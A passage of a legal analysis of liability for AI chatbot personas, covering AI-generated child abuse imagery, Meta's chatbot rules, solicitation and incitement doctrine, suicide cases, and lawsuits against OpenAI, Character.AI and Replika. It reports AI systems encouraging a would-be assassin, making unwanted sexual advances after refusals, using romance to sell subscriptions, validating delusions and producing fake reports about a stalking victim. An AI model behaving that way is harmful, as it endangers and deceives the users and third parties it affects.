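These reasons do not apply to images made without any child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show minors, because the ban covered material that was not obscene. The Court did not rule on "morphed" pictures, which alter innocent photographs of real children. Altered images of identifiable people, like those xAI's chatbot Grok has produced, therefore raise different questions from images of invented people.

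Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law, 18 U.S.C. § 1466A. It covers obscene visual depictions of minors in sexual conduct, including computer-generated ones, even if the minor does not exist. It does not cover text. In 2024, when the Justice Department announced charges against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, then-Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". The case later showed that her statement is only partly true under the Constitution.

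Prosecutors allege that Anderegg, a software engineer, used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of children, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported the account in October 2023. The government charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images and with transferring them to a minor, but conceded that none of the charged images showed a real child. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, relying on *Stanley*.

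On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld that dismissal in *Anderegg*. The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the laptop had crossed state lines and Anderegg had downloaded the software from the internet. Judge John Lee replied that this was irrelevant to a charge of keeping images at home, and that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. He also refused to limit *Stanley* to images of adults, because that decision was based on the privacy of the home.

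The government also argued that offenders could use the images to groom children, that viewing them could make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that realistic fakes make real cases harder to prove. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002. It had left room for stronger evidence linking virtual images to abuse, but the government offered none, and the judges reviewed the research themselves and found it inconclusive. They had misgivings about applying a decision that predates modern image generators, but said only the Supreme Court could change it.

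In a separate opinion, Lee and one colleague asked the Supreme Court for guidance. They noted that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If demand for AI images creates demand for real ones as training data, the 2002 decision's distinction becomes much weaker. The record in Anderegg's case contained too little evidence to settle the point. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* (Calvert, 2026) also argues that the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

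The ruling gives very little protection in cases involving personas. Anderegg still faces the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. He made the images on his own machine, whereas most people who ask a persona for a picture receive it from a company's server. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity even when the children are fictional. A user could therefore commit an offence by downloading an image that they could lawfully keep at home in the Seventh Circuit's three states. The company that sent it could also be guilty of distribution if a prosecutor proved that someone there acted knowingly.

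### What companies approved or ignored

No employee reads most conversations, so a company's earlier documents are often the best evidence of what it knew. On 14 August 2025, Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News carried the story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules allowed Meta's chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversation and to describe a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

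Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were wrong and violated company policies, which banned sexual role-play between adults and minors. He admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta did not release the revised rules. The next day, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) told the company to preserve its records for a congressional investigation.

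Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, said in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* that Meta's staff and the contract workers who train its models both consulted the document. That makes it more damaging than an ordinary moderation policy, which covers what users may post, because it set out what Meta's own product could produce. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, drew the same distinction in the Reuters story but said the legal answer was still unknown.

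The document would be weak evidence of a sex crime. Romantic talk is usually not obscene, and permission to flirt does not show that anyone at Meta meant to persuade a child to engage in sexual activity. It would be stronger evidence that Meta was careless, since it suggests that several departments had considered romantic conversations with children and allowed them. Meta could answer that its actual policies were stricter and that the document included a warning that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal.

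Kentucky's lawsuit over sexual conversations on Character.AI does not rely on any sex offence. The Commonwealth of Kentucky (2026) sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described the case as the first by a state over chatbot harm. The complaint alleges that characters on the site drew minors into sexual conversation and role-play, and that the filters were ineffective, especially in voice calls. It repeats claims from the families of two children, aged 13 and 14, who died by suicide, that characters had sexual conversations with the children.

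Kentucky also alleges that until late 2025 the company relied on whatever age a user entered, yet tracked how much declared minors and children under 13 used the service. If so, the company knew it had child users, which would help a prosecutor prove the age element of the federal offence of sending obscene matter to a minor. The prosecutor would still have to prove that someone knew what the characters were sending.

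The state instead brought five civil claims, for deceptive or unfair practices, exploitation of children's data, breaches of a data-protection statute and of privacy law, and unjust enrichment. The deception claim relies on the company's public statements. According to the complaint, Character.AI promised not to allow obscene content or the sexual exploitation of minors, and stated that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". Kentucky wants a court order and $2,000 for each wilful violation. It could prove wilfulness by showing that the company knew its safety claims were false. It would not have to show that anyone intended a particular sexual message to reach a particular child.

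## When do solicitation and incitement laws apply to a conversation with a persona?

Enticing a child is a special case of criminal solicitation, which a person may commit by urging someone else to commit a crime. The First Amendment does not protect incitement to immediate lawbreaking. Both rules were made for conversations between people. A user who asks a persona to commit a crime has a criminal purpose but is talking to software. If a persona encourages a user to commit a crime, the words may not come from anyone who wanted it to happen.

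### Asking a persona to commit a crime

Section 5.02 of the Model Penal Code defines solicitation as commanding, encouraging or requesting "another person" to engage in specific criminal conduct, with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. The other person need not agree, and may be an undercover police officer.

The US Supreme Court used a similar definition in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen had taken nearly $2 million from hundreds of noncitizens by falsely promising that adult adoption would make them US citizens. Prosecutors charged him under a federal law against encouraging or inducing noncitizens to enter or stay in the country illegally. Hansen argued that "encourage" covered a great deal of innocent speech. The Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, giving the word its specialised meaning in criminal law, the intentional encouragement of an unlawful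 act, which the First Amendment does not protect. A chatbot persona can easily sound encouraging, but after *Hansen* a prosecutor relying on a statute that uses the word "encourage" will probably have to prove that some human meant to bring about the crime.

A user who types a request for a murder into a companion app may intend for the murder to happen, but has probably not solicited "another person". The Model Penal Code defines a person as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, and a language model is none of these. A prosecutor could argue that the user was addressing the company that runs the persona, but the user was not asking its staff to kill anyone and probably didn't expect them to read the message.

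This gap does little harm if the persona can only talk. It would matter more if the persona were an AI agent that could send emails or move money, but then the prosecutor wouldn't need solicitation law. Someone who orders an agent to empty a stranger's bank account is using a tool to steal. The user is guilty of theft if the agent succeeds, and may be guilty of attempt if it fails. Under the Model Penal Code, attempt requires a "substantial step" towards the crime, and the code's examples include soliciting an innocent agent to carry out part of the offence.

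Asking a persona for advice is usually too early a step to count as a criminal attempt. A user who asks how a building is guarded may be planning a burglary or writing a novel, and some states require the defendant to have come very close to completing the crime. The conversation matters more if the user then buys equipment or visits the building, because it can show why the user did so.

Attempt law could also apply to a user who wrongly believes that the persona is a human contract killer. Under the Model Penal Code, a solicitation that never reaches its recipient still counts if the speaker meant it to reach them. Not every state has adopted that rule. In *State v. Cotton* (1990), a New Mexico appeals court overturned solicitation convictions because the defendant's letters asking his wife to influence a witness had never reached her. Police can avoid the problem by having an officer communicate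 with the suspect. In 2020, a Michigan woman, Wendy Wein, filled in a form on a fake website that offered contract killings. The site's owner alerted the police, and an undercover trooper met Wein, who later pleaded guilty to solicitation of murder. If software had handled the whole exchange, her lawyer could have argued that she solicited nobody.

Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime. Federal courts require at least two people who genuinely agree, so a defendant cannot conspire with a government informer alone. Many states follow the Model Penal Code, under which a defendant can be guilty even if the other party only pretended to agree. But that party must still be a person, so a user and a persona cannot form a criminal conspiracy. Their conversation could, however, help prove a conspiracy between the user and another person.

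### When the persona encourages the user

The user is "another person", so a persona's encouragement can meet that part of the definition of solicitation. But there is usually no human whose purpose was to promote the crime. A company's general knowledge that its model sometimes endorses violent plans does not amount to that purpose.

The most likely exception is an author who writes a persona to recruit users for an attack, much like one who builds a persona to groom children. The author's instructions would have to concern specific criminal conduct, so writing a villain who is generally enthusiastic about violence would not be enough.

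The English case *R v Chail* (2023) shows how a court treats a persona's encouragement when nobody behind the persona shared the user's plan. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Earlier that month, he had joined the companion app Replika and created a persona called Sarai. They exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual. Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and discussed his plan. It responded with admiration and assured him that he could carry out the plan.

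Chail pleaded guilty to making a threat to kill, possessing an offensive weapon and an offence under the Treason Act 1842. On 5 October 2023, Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a psychiatric hospital, followed by five years on licence. The conversations were evidence about Chail's intentions and his mental illness. He was psychotic by the time he reached the castle, but the judge found that his homicidal thoughts had begun before the psychosis. Chail wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops killed hundreds of Indians, and had already sought jobs that might bring him close to the royal family.

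Prosecutors charged only Chail. English law does not require proof that encouragement caused a crime, so his earlier plans would not by themselves have excused anyone who encouraged him. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, someone can be guilty of encouraging an offence if they intended to encourage it, or if they believed that it would be committed and that their act would encourage it, even if they didn't want it to happen. But employees of Luka, the company behind Replika, could hardly have believed that Chail would attack the Queen unless they knew what he was telling Sarai.

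### Incitement over several weeks

The modern US rule on incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had said at a filmed rally that "revengeance" against the government was possible. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. The speaker must therefore intend the lawless action. *Brandenburg* limits what the law may punish but does not itself create an offence, so a prosecutor still needs a statute that makes the speech a crime, and a victim who sues still needs grounds for a claim in tort.

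Intent is the hardest requirement to meet in a case about a persona. In *Counterman*, the 2023 threats case, the Supreme Court said that incitement requires words intended to produce disorder, not just likely to produce it. A claimant might ask a court to infer intent from the persona's own messages, as Ayres and Balkin would allow. But many dangerous replies don't advocate anything. Praising a plan the user has already announced is closer to advocacy than answering a question about opening hours, though the opening hours may be more useful to an attacker.

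The imminence requirement is also hard to meet. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court protected an anti-war demonstrator who had said that protesters would take the street "later", because this advocated at most illegal action at some indefinite future time. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the civil rights leader Charles Evers had warned that people who violated a boycott of white merchants would have their necks broken. Some violence occurred, but weeks or months after the speeches, and the Court refused to hold Evers liable for the merchants' losses. *Claiborne* also shows that *Brandenburg* applies in civil cases.

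In a conversation lasting weeks, the messages that most influence a user may come long before the crime. Under *Hess* and *Claiborne*, those messages are probably protected. A claimant would have to rely on messages from the final hours, when the persona may have said only that a building was busy at lunchtime, which advocates nothing. The claimant could ask the court to read the conversation as a whole, so that the early encouragement gives meaning to the later answers. This has some merit because a persona with memory may be continuing one conversation. But it would weaken the imminence requirement, which gives listeners time to reconsider and other people time to answer the speaker.

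Likelihood is the easiest requirement to meet. A speaker at a rally knows little about any one listener, whereas a user may have told a persona that they are desperate, have a plan and have chosen a date. Words that would be harmless to most users can be very dangerous to that user. However, these disclosures help to prove only what information the system received, not that any human at the company knew it.

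### Help that is not incitement

*Brandenburg* protects advocacy, but it does not always protect detailed help with a crime. The main precedent is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a 1997 decision by the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states. Paladin had published a manual for contract killers. In 1993 James Perry followed many of its instructions when he murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and a nurse. Horn's former husband had hired him. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

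The trial judge dismissed the case under *Brandenburg* because the book did not urge anyone to kill immediately. The appeals court reversed, holding that the First Amendment does not protect speech that amounts to aiding and abetting a crime. It distinguished abstract advocacy from detailed instruction. Courts had already upheld convictions of people who showed others how to file false tax forms. Paladin's insurers settled in 1999 before trial, and the company stopped selling the book.

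Claimants may want to compare an AI persona to the manual in *Rice*, because a persona can give much more specific help than a book by adapting its answers to the user's plans and answering follow-up questions. But Paladin made a highly unusual concession in that case. To get an early ruling on the First Amendment, it agreed that the court could assume it had intended criminals to use the manual to plan murders. The appeals court warned that the First Amendment might well bar liability where a publisher merely foresaw or knew that someone could misuse its information. An AI company is unlikely to make the same concession, and its published rules against helping with violence are evidence that it had no such intention.

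*Rice* relied partly on a broader rule that the First Amendment does not protect speech integral to criminal conduct. The rule comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union picketed an ice company to make it agree to stop selling to non-union pedlars. Such an agreement would have been an illegal restraint of trade under Missouri law. The Supreme Court held that the union's use of words did not exempt it from that law. The rule also explains why the state can punish an offer to sell drugs or an order to an accomplice.

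Under *Giboney*, speech that helps a criminal is punishable only if there is an underlying offence and prosecutors prove its mental element. A user who asks a persona to write a ransom note is using the text to commit a crime. The company that generated the note has helped the criminal, but aiding and abetting generally requires an intention to help.

### Encouraging suicide

Solicitation and incitement laws do not usually cover suicide, because US states no longer treat it as a crime. Many states have special laws against assisting suicide, and some of these also forbid encouraging it.

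In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the First Amendment treats encouraging suicide and assisting it differently. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, had posed online as a suicidal young woman and persuaded people to enter suicide pacts with him. Two of them, one in England and one in Canada, killed themselves. Minnesota law made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist a suicide. The court rejected the state's argument that his messages were speech integral to crime, because suicide was legal. It struck down the bans on advising and encouraging because they covered too much speech, including general discussion with no direct connection to a death. It upheld the ban on assisting, which can cover words that give a particular person what they need to end their life. On remand, the trial judge found Melchert-Dinkel guilty of assisting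 the suicide in England.

On that reasoning, if a persona's words were a human's, expressing approval of a user's suicide would be protected, but giving the user detailed instructions might not be. A corporation can also commit Minnesota's offence of assisting suicide, and in 2015 a jury convicted Final Exit Network, a right-to-die organisation. However, the statute requires intention, and the organisation's volunteers had deliberately given guidance to the woman who died.

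Massachusetts went further in *Commonwealth v. Carter*. Michelle Carter was 17 in 2014 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, killed himself after she had encouraged him for days by text message and telephone. The trial judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter because she told Roy to resume his attempt after he had broken it off, then neither called for help nor told him to stop. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019, holding that the First Amendment did not protect her words because they were integral to the crime of manslaughter. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Massachusetts had no special law on assisting suicide, but manslaughter there requires only wanton or reckless conduct, so the prosecution did not have to prove that she wanted Roy to die.

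A companion chatbot can have the same kind of long, private influence over a user that Carter had over Roy. The company that runs it would be harder to convict, because Carter knew what was happening when she spoke. A closer precedent for prosecuting an executive might be *Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944), which upheld a nightclub owner's manslaughter convictions after hundreds of people died in a fire at his club, where exits were locked or hidden. The owner was in hospital that night, but he was guilty because he had recklessly disregarded the safety of people his business had invited in. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that an AI company owes its users a similar duty, and that the executive knew how serious the danger was.

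Under California Penal Code section 401, anyone who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages another to commit suicide" commits a felony. Several lawsuits against OpenAI base negligence claims on this law. California lets a claimant argue that a defendant who broke a safety law should be presumed negligent if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of victim. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped 12 lawsuits over ChatGPT, and the petition cites both section 401 and the state's involuntary manslaughter law.

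Because section 401 uses the word "deliberately", a negligence claimant who relies on it may have to prove a guilty mind. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim against the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record companies over a 19-year-old's suicide. The court read section 401 as requiring active and intentional participation in the events leading to the death. A persona's replies to one user look much more like participation than a song does, but the company can still deny that it participated intentionally. It could also cite *Melchert-Dinkel* to challenge the words "advises" and "encourages", though that decision does not bind California courts. Claimants can avoid these problems by relying on ordinary negligence instead.

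### The Florida State University lawsuit

The same problems arise when a user kills other people. On 17 April 2025, a gunman at Florida State University killed two people and wounded several others. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of those killed, sued OpenAI and the alleged gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court on 10 May 2026.

Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Ikner, a student at the university, planned the attack over months with information from ChatGPT. PBS reported that state authorities had disclosed that the chatbot answered questions about timing, location and weapons. According to the complaint, the conversations together would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was about to harm others. It alleges that ChatGPT either failed to make the connection or was never designed to, and that it did not alert a human reviewer. The complaint also alleges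 that ChatGPT validated Ikner's delusions and reinforced his fixation on a mass shooting.

The complaint describes ChatGPT's part as "co-conspiring" with Ikner, but a conspiracy claim would require OpenAI to have agreed to the attack. Joshi relies instead on claims such as gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn. She argues that OpenAI could have built in better detection of dangerous intentions and passed more conversations to human reviewers. She also claims negligent entrustment, the theory used against someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk driver. She argues that OpenAI could suspend accounts and knew or should have known that Ikner was dangerous.

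According to Claims Journal (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime and had "provided factual responses to questions". That is a strong answer to an accusation of incitement, because stating facts is not advocacy. It answers *Rice* less completely, since the instructions in a criminal manual can also be factual. But *Rice* does not bind a court in Florida, and Joshi would still have to overcome the warning in *Rice* about publishers who merely foresaw misuse.

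In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replied in October that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported. The motion appeared to still be pending in early December 2026.

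OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn is probably stronger than its argument about foreseeability. American law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime unless there is a special relationship. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to hold a psychiatrist liable for failing to warn a man whom a patient later killed. OpenAI can argue that it had even less reason than a psychiatrist to predict violence. Joshi's best response is that ChatGPT allegedly gave Ikner useful answers as well as failing to warn anyone, whereas a psychiatrist who fails to call the police has done nothing to assist the attack. Florida's rule that people must take care when their own activity creates a foreseeable risk fits that allegation better.

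OpenAI's policies could also help Joshi. *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the company says it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence" and notifies the police when conversations suggest an imminent and credible risk to others. Joshi alleges that OpenAI voluntarily took on a duty to warn the public. A general policy is weak proof of a legal duty to a particular stranger, but it is some evidence that OpenAI foresaw this kind of harm.

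The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada have stronger evidence of knowledge, because OpenAI had banned the attacker's account. The families allege that the company knew about the plans eight months beforehand, whereas Joshi alleges that nobody at OpenAI reviewed Ikner's conversations. Companies therefore have an incentive not to look for dangerous users, because claimants can use what they learn against them. A negligence rule can reduce that incentive by also counting what the company should have detected, but a criminal rule that requires actual knowledge cannot.

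Other people have since sued over the shooting. In July 2026 Elizabeth Mall filed a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* that also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued in August, according to Cross's *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026). The theory also extends beyond mass shootings. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian describes a California case over a man who killed his mother and then himself, and expects the negligence claims in such cases to depend largely on causation.

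### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Attorney General James Uthmeier announced it on 21 April 2026, after prosecutors had reviewed the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

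The investigation relies on a Florida law that makes anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as guilty as the person who commits it. But Florida's standard jury instructions require that the helper consciously intended the crime to be committed and said or did something meant to help or encourage it. Even if ChatGPT's answers helped the gunman, the state would have to find that intent in a person and attribute it to OpenAI. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* reported that Uthmeier acknowledged the case was "uncharted territory" but pointed out that corporations have long faced criminal liability.

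The subpoenas suggest that prosecutors are looking for people who knew of the danger. The Florida Attorney General's Office demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats and on reporting crimes, covering March 2024 to April 2026. It also asked for organisational charts and lists of employees working on ChatGPT for three dates, including the day of the shooting. These records could show who was responsible for safety and whether OpenAI followed its own rules. They would be good evidence of negligence, but without something much more specific, they would not show that anyone wanted the attack to happen.

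OpenAI could also rely on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding an Islamic State attack in Istanbul. The companies allegedly knew that the group used their services, but they had not consciously taken part in the attack. Florida could answer that Twitter only carried other people's posts, whereas ChatGPT composed its replies to the gunman. This difference strengthens the evidence that ChatGPT assisted him, but it does not show that OpenAI intended to help him commit the crime.

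The investigation was still open when Florida brought a separate civil suit in June, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office, and the state had apparently not charged OpenAI by early December. In September, Uthmeier said he would seek new criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). Such a law might require only recklessness, which would be much easier to prove than a wish for the crime to happen. Florida could not use it against OpenAI over the 2025 shooting, because the US Constitution bars states from punishing conduct under a criminal law passed afterwards.

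## Can a persona harass or threaten someone, and can a user harass a persona?

Laws against harassment and threats protect people from fear and distress, so they can apply even if no further crime follows. A persona's messages can cause that fear and distress, but these laws protect only human victims, and most require a human offender who acted deliberately or at least recklessly.

### What counts as harassment or a threat

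State laws vary, but criminal harassment and stalking usually require repeated conduct aimed at a particular person by someone who intends to cause fear or distress or knows they are causing it. Many laws also require that the victim suffered serious distress, or that a reasonable person would have. The main federal law on online stalking, 18 U.S.C. § 2261A, requires at least two acts that show a continuing purpose, and an intent to harm, harass or intimidate. California's stalking law also requires a credible threat intended to put the victim in reasonable fear for their own or their family's safety.

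A single message can be a crime if it is a true threat, meaning a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence, whether or not the speaker plans to carry it out. The leading case, *Counterman v. Colorado*, was a stalking prosecution. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. She never replied, and she blocked him repeatedly, but he kept writing from new accounts. Some messages implied that he was watching her, and one told her to die.

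In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the state had convicted a man of stalking without having to prove that he understood how his messages would come across. The Supreme Court set the conviction aside because the First Amendment requires proof of at least recklessness. In a separate opinion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought recklessness was easily enough in a stalking case, since repeated, unwanted contact with one person is unlikely to be an innocent mistake. That inference is weaker for a persona, which may contact someone repeatedly without any human having decided to persist.

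### Unwanted advances from a persona

Reviews of the companion app Replika describe conduct that would look very much like harassment if a human did it. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews from the US Google Play Store, posted from September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 that software classed as negative. They then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to find 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Human readers rejected 240 of these, leaving 800.

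In 177 of the 800 reviews, users described persistent sexual behaviour by Replika, often after they had said no. In 106, users complained that it sent unwanted sexual pictures or asked for their own photos. In 85, users reported that safety features had failed. One had chosen the "brother" setting to stop Replika flirting and said that it flirted anyway. There were also 93 complaints that the chatbot used sexual or romantic talk to sell subscriptions, and 21 reviews were by people who said they were minors. Some reviews fell into several categories, and 317 gave too little detail to classify further.

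The study does not show how common such behaviour was. The 800 reviews were about half a percent of those collected, and complaints of this kind peaked at 2.97% of reviews in December 2022. But most users never write a review, and those who do may be unusually angry or pleased. The researchers did not see the conversations, and they would have missed any complaint the software failed to flag. They also defined harassment by its effect on the user, so a review could qualify without any sign that a human intended the behaviour.

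Intent is the main obstacle to a criminal case against Luka, the company behind Replika. If Luka designed the app to send blurred sexual pictures to people who wanted a friend, it deliberately made sexual approaches to them. But its aim was presumably to sell subscriptions, and the federal law requires intent to harass, intimidate or harm. A prosecutor would have a better chance under a state law that requires only knowledge, particularly with evidence that managers knew users were rejecting these approaches and kept the feature.

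Luka had some control over the behaviour. According to Namvarpour and colleagues, complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, and fell sharply after the company restricted sexual features in early 2023. News coverage may also have affected what people wrote about.

Threats are harder to prove, because a user who knows that a persona has no body has little reason to expect violence from it. However, some Replika reviewers thought they were talking to employees of Luka, its maker, after receiving messages that claimed the sender was human or was watching them through their cameras. One reported panic attacks and sleepless nights after a message said Replika would chase them. A prosecutor would still need to show that someone at the company had consciously disregarded the risk of such messages.

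Unlike the singer in *Counterman*, a Replika user can end the contact by deleting the app. Harassment laws do not generally require victims to cut off contact before going to the police. But if the user kept opening the conversation, a jury may doubt that the contact was unwanted or that the distress was substantial. In a civil case, the company could argue that the user accepted the risk or was partly to blame. A claim for intentionally causing emotional distress also requires outrageous conduct, and the court in *Garcia* dismissed such a claim.

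A user's ability to leave the conversation also matters under the First Amendment, because courts often expect people who dislike speech to look away. The rule is different once someone has told the speaker to stop. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them mail after they received advertising they considered sexually provocative. By analogy, a state could probably require a persona to stop making sexual remarks to a user who has refused them, without having to show that anyone intended to harass the user.

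Namvarpour and colleagues argue that people who rely on a chatbot for emotional support may not feel free to leave, and they compare this to the pressure on employees to put up with harassment. The comparison is weak for someone who has just downloaded the app, but much stronger for a child or for a lonely user who has confided in the same character for a year.

### Abuse of a persona

A user who repeatedly insults and threatens a persona has not harassed or threatened anyone in the legal sense, because software is not a person and cannot be frightened. The deployer can treat the abuse as a breach of its terms of service and close the user's account.

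The words may matter more if they concern a real person, as when a user builds a persona of a former partner and describes killing her. Even then, the conversation is probably not a threat unless the user expects it to reach her or someone else it might intimidate. In *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against Jake Baker, a student who had exchanged emails with another man about abducting and torturing women and girls. The court held that the emails were not threats because they were not meant to intimidate anyone. A private conversation with a persona is even further from a threat. But if the user later follows the real woman home, prosecutors could use the conversation as evidence of his intent.

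A human worker may also read the messages. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users brought a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Abuse aimed at a fictional character can distress a worker, but the user has not targeted the worker and may not know that anyone is reading. A threat to shoot the company's staff is different because it targets real people. The main question would then be whether the user meant the threat to reach them or knew that it might. A notice saying that employees review conversations would help the prosecution show that the user knew.

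The company also gains knowledge through its reviewers. If a reviewer learns that a user is planning to attack a named woman, the company can no longer say that only its software had that information.

### The San Francisco stalking case

On 9 April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. According to her *Complaint*, he was a 53-year-old entrepreneur who came to believe he had cured sleep apnoea, and ChatGPT encouraged the belief. When she urged him to see a mental health professional in July 2025, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

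She alleges that after she ended the relationship, ChatGPT produced dozens of reports about her that looked like psychological assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. Some cited a clinical referencing style that does not exist. He sent reports to her family, friends and business contacts.

On 28 August 2025, OpenAI closed his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it restored the account and apologised. Soon afterwards, he sent OpenAI's safety team a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name. On 13 November, Doe wrote to OpenAI, identified him as her stalker and asked it to ban him permanently. OpenAI's support team called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more.

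His messages then became more threatening. On 31 December, he left a voicemail suggesting that her legs might not stay intact. The same day, he allegedly used ChatGPT to encode a message about her being missing and possibly dead, which he sent to her and her family. A week later he texted, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him in January on charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, but on 8 April it ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time.

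These allegations fit the usual elements of stalking well, and there was a separate warrant for his arrest for electronic harassment and stalking. ChatGPT's involvement might make his intent harder to prove, because it allegedly told him that insulting Doe was a strategic move to protect them both from further distress. A defendant who believed that might say he never meant to harass her, but this would hardly explain a text asking who was going to kill her.

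Doe is suing OpenAI for negligence, negligent entrustment, defective design, failure to warn and unfair business practices, not for stalking, so she does not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted to frighten her. Her main advantage is that she warned OpenAI directly, in writing. In the Florida State University case, Law360 reported, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. It cannot easily make the same argument about harassment that Doe had already described to it.

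Her evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen violence is less clear. She had not seen the chat logs when she sued, and relied largely on what her former boyfriend had sent her. The *Complaint* says that the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" when an employee reviewed it in August, but cites a screenshot from late September. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh suggests that the second title probably refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women suffocates their babies, rather than to violence.

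OpenAI said that it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with Doe's report in November if "the situation" includes the stalking. Because OpenAI had reversed a suspension before, Doe's *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) sought a court order to keep the man off all OpenAI products and make the company ensure that he had not created new accounts.

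On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. OpenAI had objected that barring someone from all use of ChatGPT would violate the First Amendment. It cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Volokh thought the concern was serious. OpenAI is free to close an account, but a court was ordering it to, and the user was not a party to the case and had no chance to object.

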